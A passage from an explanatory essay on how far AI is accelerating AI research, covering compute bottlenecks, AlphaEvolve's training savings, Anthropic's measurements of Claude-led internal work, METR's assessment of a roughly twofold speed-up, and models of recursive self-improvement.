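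More labour can also go into choosing experiments well, and the gains can be large. Ten ideas that average two standard deviations above random designs are worth about 3,000 random ones. Good judgement can therefore replace much of the compute needed to find a design, but not the compute needed to confirm that it works. For Context-First DeltaNet, the linear-attention design found by the team of 16 agents, the final comparison at 1.3 billion parameters took about three times as much compute as the search. An agent that proposed the winning design immediately would have saved only about a quarter of the total.

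More efficient training also reduces the compute each experiment needs. Whitfill and Wu point out that it reduces the compute needed to train frontier models in the same proportion. A laboratory that uses a twofold gain to train a model with twice the effective compute will also want experiments twice as large, so it can run no more of them than before. The gain increases the number of useful experiments only if smaller ones remain informative.

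### AlphaEvolve's 1 percent

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind AI system that evolves programs, has cut the time needed to train Google's language models by 1 percent, according to a Google DeepMind figure cited by Whitfill and Wu. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of scientific agents, lists AlphaEvolve's main engineering uses as data-centre scheduling, circuit design, compiler-generated code and kernels for matrix multiplication. Kernels are the low-level routines that carry out a network's arithmetic on a chip. Most of this work makes existing computations run faster without changing the architecture.

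Saving 1 percent of the compute in a large training run can easily pay for a search. Training Meta's Llama 70B took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. One percent of that is 56,000 GPU-hours at 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second, worth about 111,000 dollars at 2 dollars per GPU-hour. The whole search for Context-First DeltaNet used about 900 GPU-hours. AlphaEvolve's search probably also used far less compute than it saved, because a program can check and time a kernel without training a model, and the saving recurs in every later run that uses the same code.

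But a search that recovers its cost isn't necessarily self-sustaining. If efficiency triples every year, ordinary progress delivers a 1 percent gain about every three days. Cunningham and colleagues note that kernel improvements are also limited, because a kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Gains like these would produce what they call a growth spurt, which stops when some other part of training becomes the limit. If two parts of training cost the same and AI made one of them free, training would become only twice as efficient, as in the example with $\sigma = 0.5$.

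### What Anthropic disclosed

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It measures how much of the company's research is done by AI, and also covers how well the company oversees its agents and how it divides its compute.

For the first measure, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude studied how people and AI systems did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude led about 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading means doing most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervise. Claude was at least a collaborator in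 more than 90 percent of the measured work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

A rise from under 1 to 26 percent in six months is striking, even though Claude rated its own company's use of Claude. But Claude didn't necessarily produce 26 percent of the progress, because a task it leads may matter much less than deciding what to train next.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that Anthropic also estimated that AI-driven research used about 12 percent of its research and development compute in one week of July, and safety work about 6 percent. Two days before Anthropic released its measurements, Cunningham and colleagues had listed laboratories' spending on AI labour as missing data. They argue that if a firm spends its money well, the share it spends on AI labour shows how much its research depends on that labour. Multiplying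 that share by about 0.15 to 0.3 gives the effect of one point on the capabilities index.

If the whole 12 percent paid for AI labour, one point would raise research effort by about 2 to 4 percent, well below the threshold of 15. Counting wages in the total would make the share smaller, as would leaving out any compute agents used for experiments. However, the multiplier comes from older data, and firms may spend too little on a tool that is improving quickly.

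Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart showing that the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 in June and $600 by late August. At $100 an hour, $600 would pay a person for six hours.

### METR's assessment

METR staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. On 5 November, they published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Their main estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

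The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. The 95 percent confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

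METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and that other causes probably mattered more in late 2025 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Progress can also speed up for reasons unrelated to AI's role in its own development. Epoch AI found a 90 percent acceleration in April 2024, around the time laboratories turned to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning.

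Outsiders can't check much of METR's case because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. METR and Anthropic researchers remained uncertain even after seeing all of that evidence, because much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's public and confidential statements also differed. In August it said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a confidential version that METR read put the central estimate just below 2 and allowed that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in that version.

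### How much of this is architecture search?

Automated search probably accounts for a small part of the speed-up, though nobody has published a figure. METR's estimate covers everything that makes a model score better, including data, reinforcement learning, software and ordinary engineering. Globaia, summarising the assessment, reports that the speed-up came mainly from AI helping researchers. AI systems could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on their own, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

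Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help less with architectures than with work that a program can check with little compute, such as making a finished model run faster. ASI-Evolve's results are consistent with this, since its cleaned training data raised scores more than its best new architecture did.

The effect on AI development also depends on whether a new architecture improves efficiency or capability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates progress that lets the same compute do more AI research from progress that lets AI take over tasks only people could do before. In its model, research tasks complement each other, so more efficient AI labour doesn't remove the need for people to do the rest. Nvidia's Jet-Nemotron, which matched similar-sized models while generating long texts much faster, is mainly an efficiency gain. Such a design would let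 a laboratory run more copies of an agent, but each copy would still need human help with the same tasks.

### Is compute already holding the loop back?

The case for a compute bottleneck rests mainly on how laboratories have worked so far. They have expanded their compute enormously while making progress, so nobody has seen how fast algorithms would improve without that growth. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. It also estimates that OpenAI still used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, which left the company room to grow faster than the world's supply. Once the leading laboratories use most of that supply, their growth will depend on how fast factories can make chips. Even in Anthropic's scenario for full self-improvement, as The Decoder describes it, compute remains the only limit on the pace.

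On the other side, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads this as a sign that AI could fully automate its own development in less than a year, but notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The redaction makes METR's finding hard to assess, though the people who made it did see the data. Two of the people who wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* had reached a similar view in a July note for METR. They listed shortages of data, training compute and experiments as possible limits, but did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

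A doubling of the pace is too small to show which side is right. In a survey that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier 2026 model, staff reported that AI made them roughly four times as productive. Such reports are hard to interpret, but if this one is accurate and compute has followed its usual path, the CES formula with equal weights gives a speed-up of 1.6 for $\sigma = 0.5$, 2.0 for $\sigma = 1$ and 2.3 for $\sigma = 2.58$. All three lie within METR's range of 1.3 to 3, although the speed-up has a ceiling only for $\sigma = 0.5$.

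The predictions diverge as labour grows further, reaching 1.8, 3.2 and 4.6 with ten times the labour and the same compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and experiment compute, using AI agents for the labour to keep the cost down. Results from teams with ten times as many agents but no extra GPUs would show fairly quickly whether the ceiling exists, if the agents were good enough to stand in for researchers.
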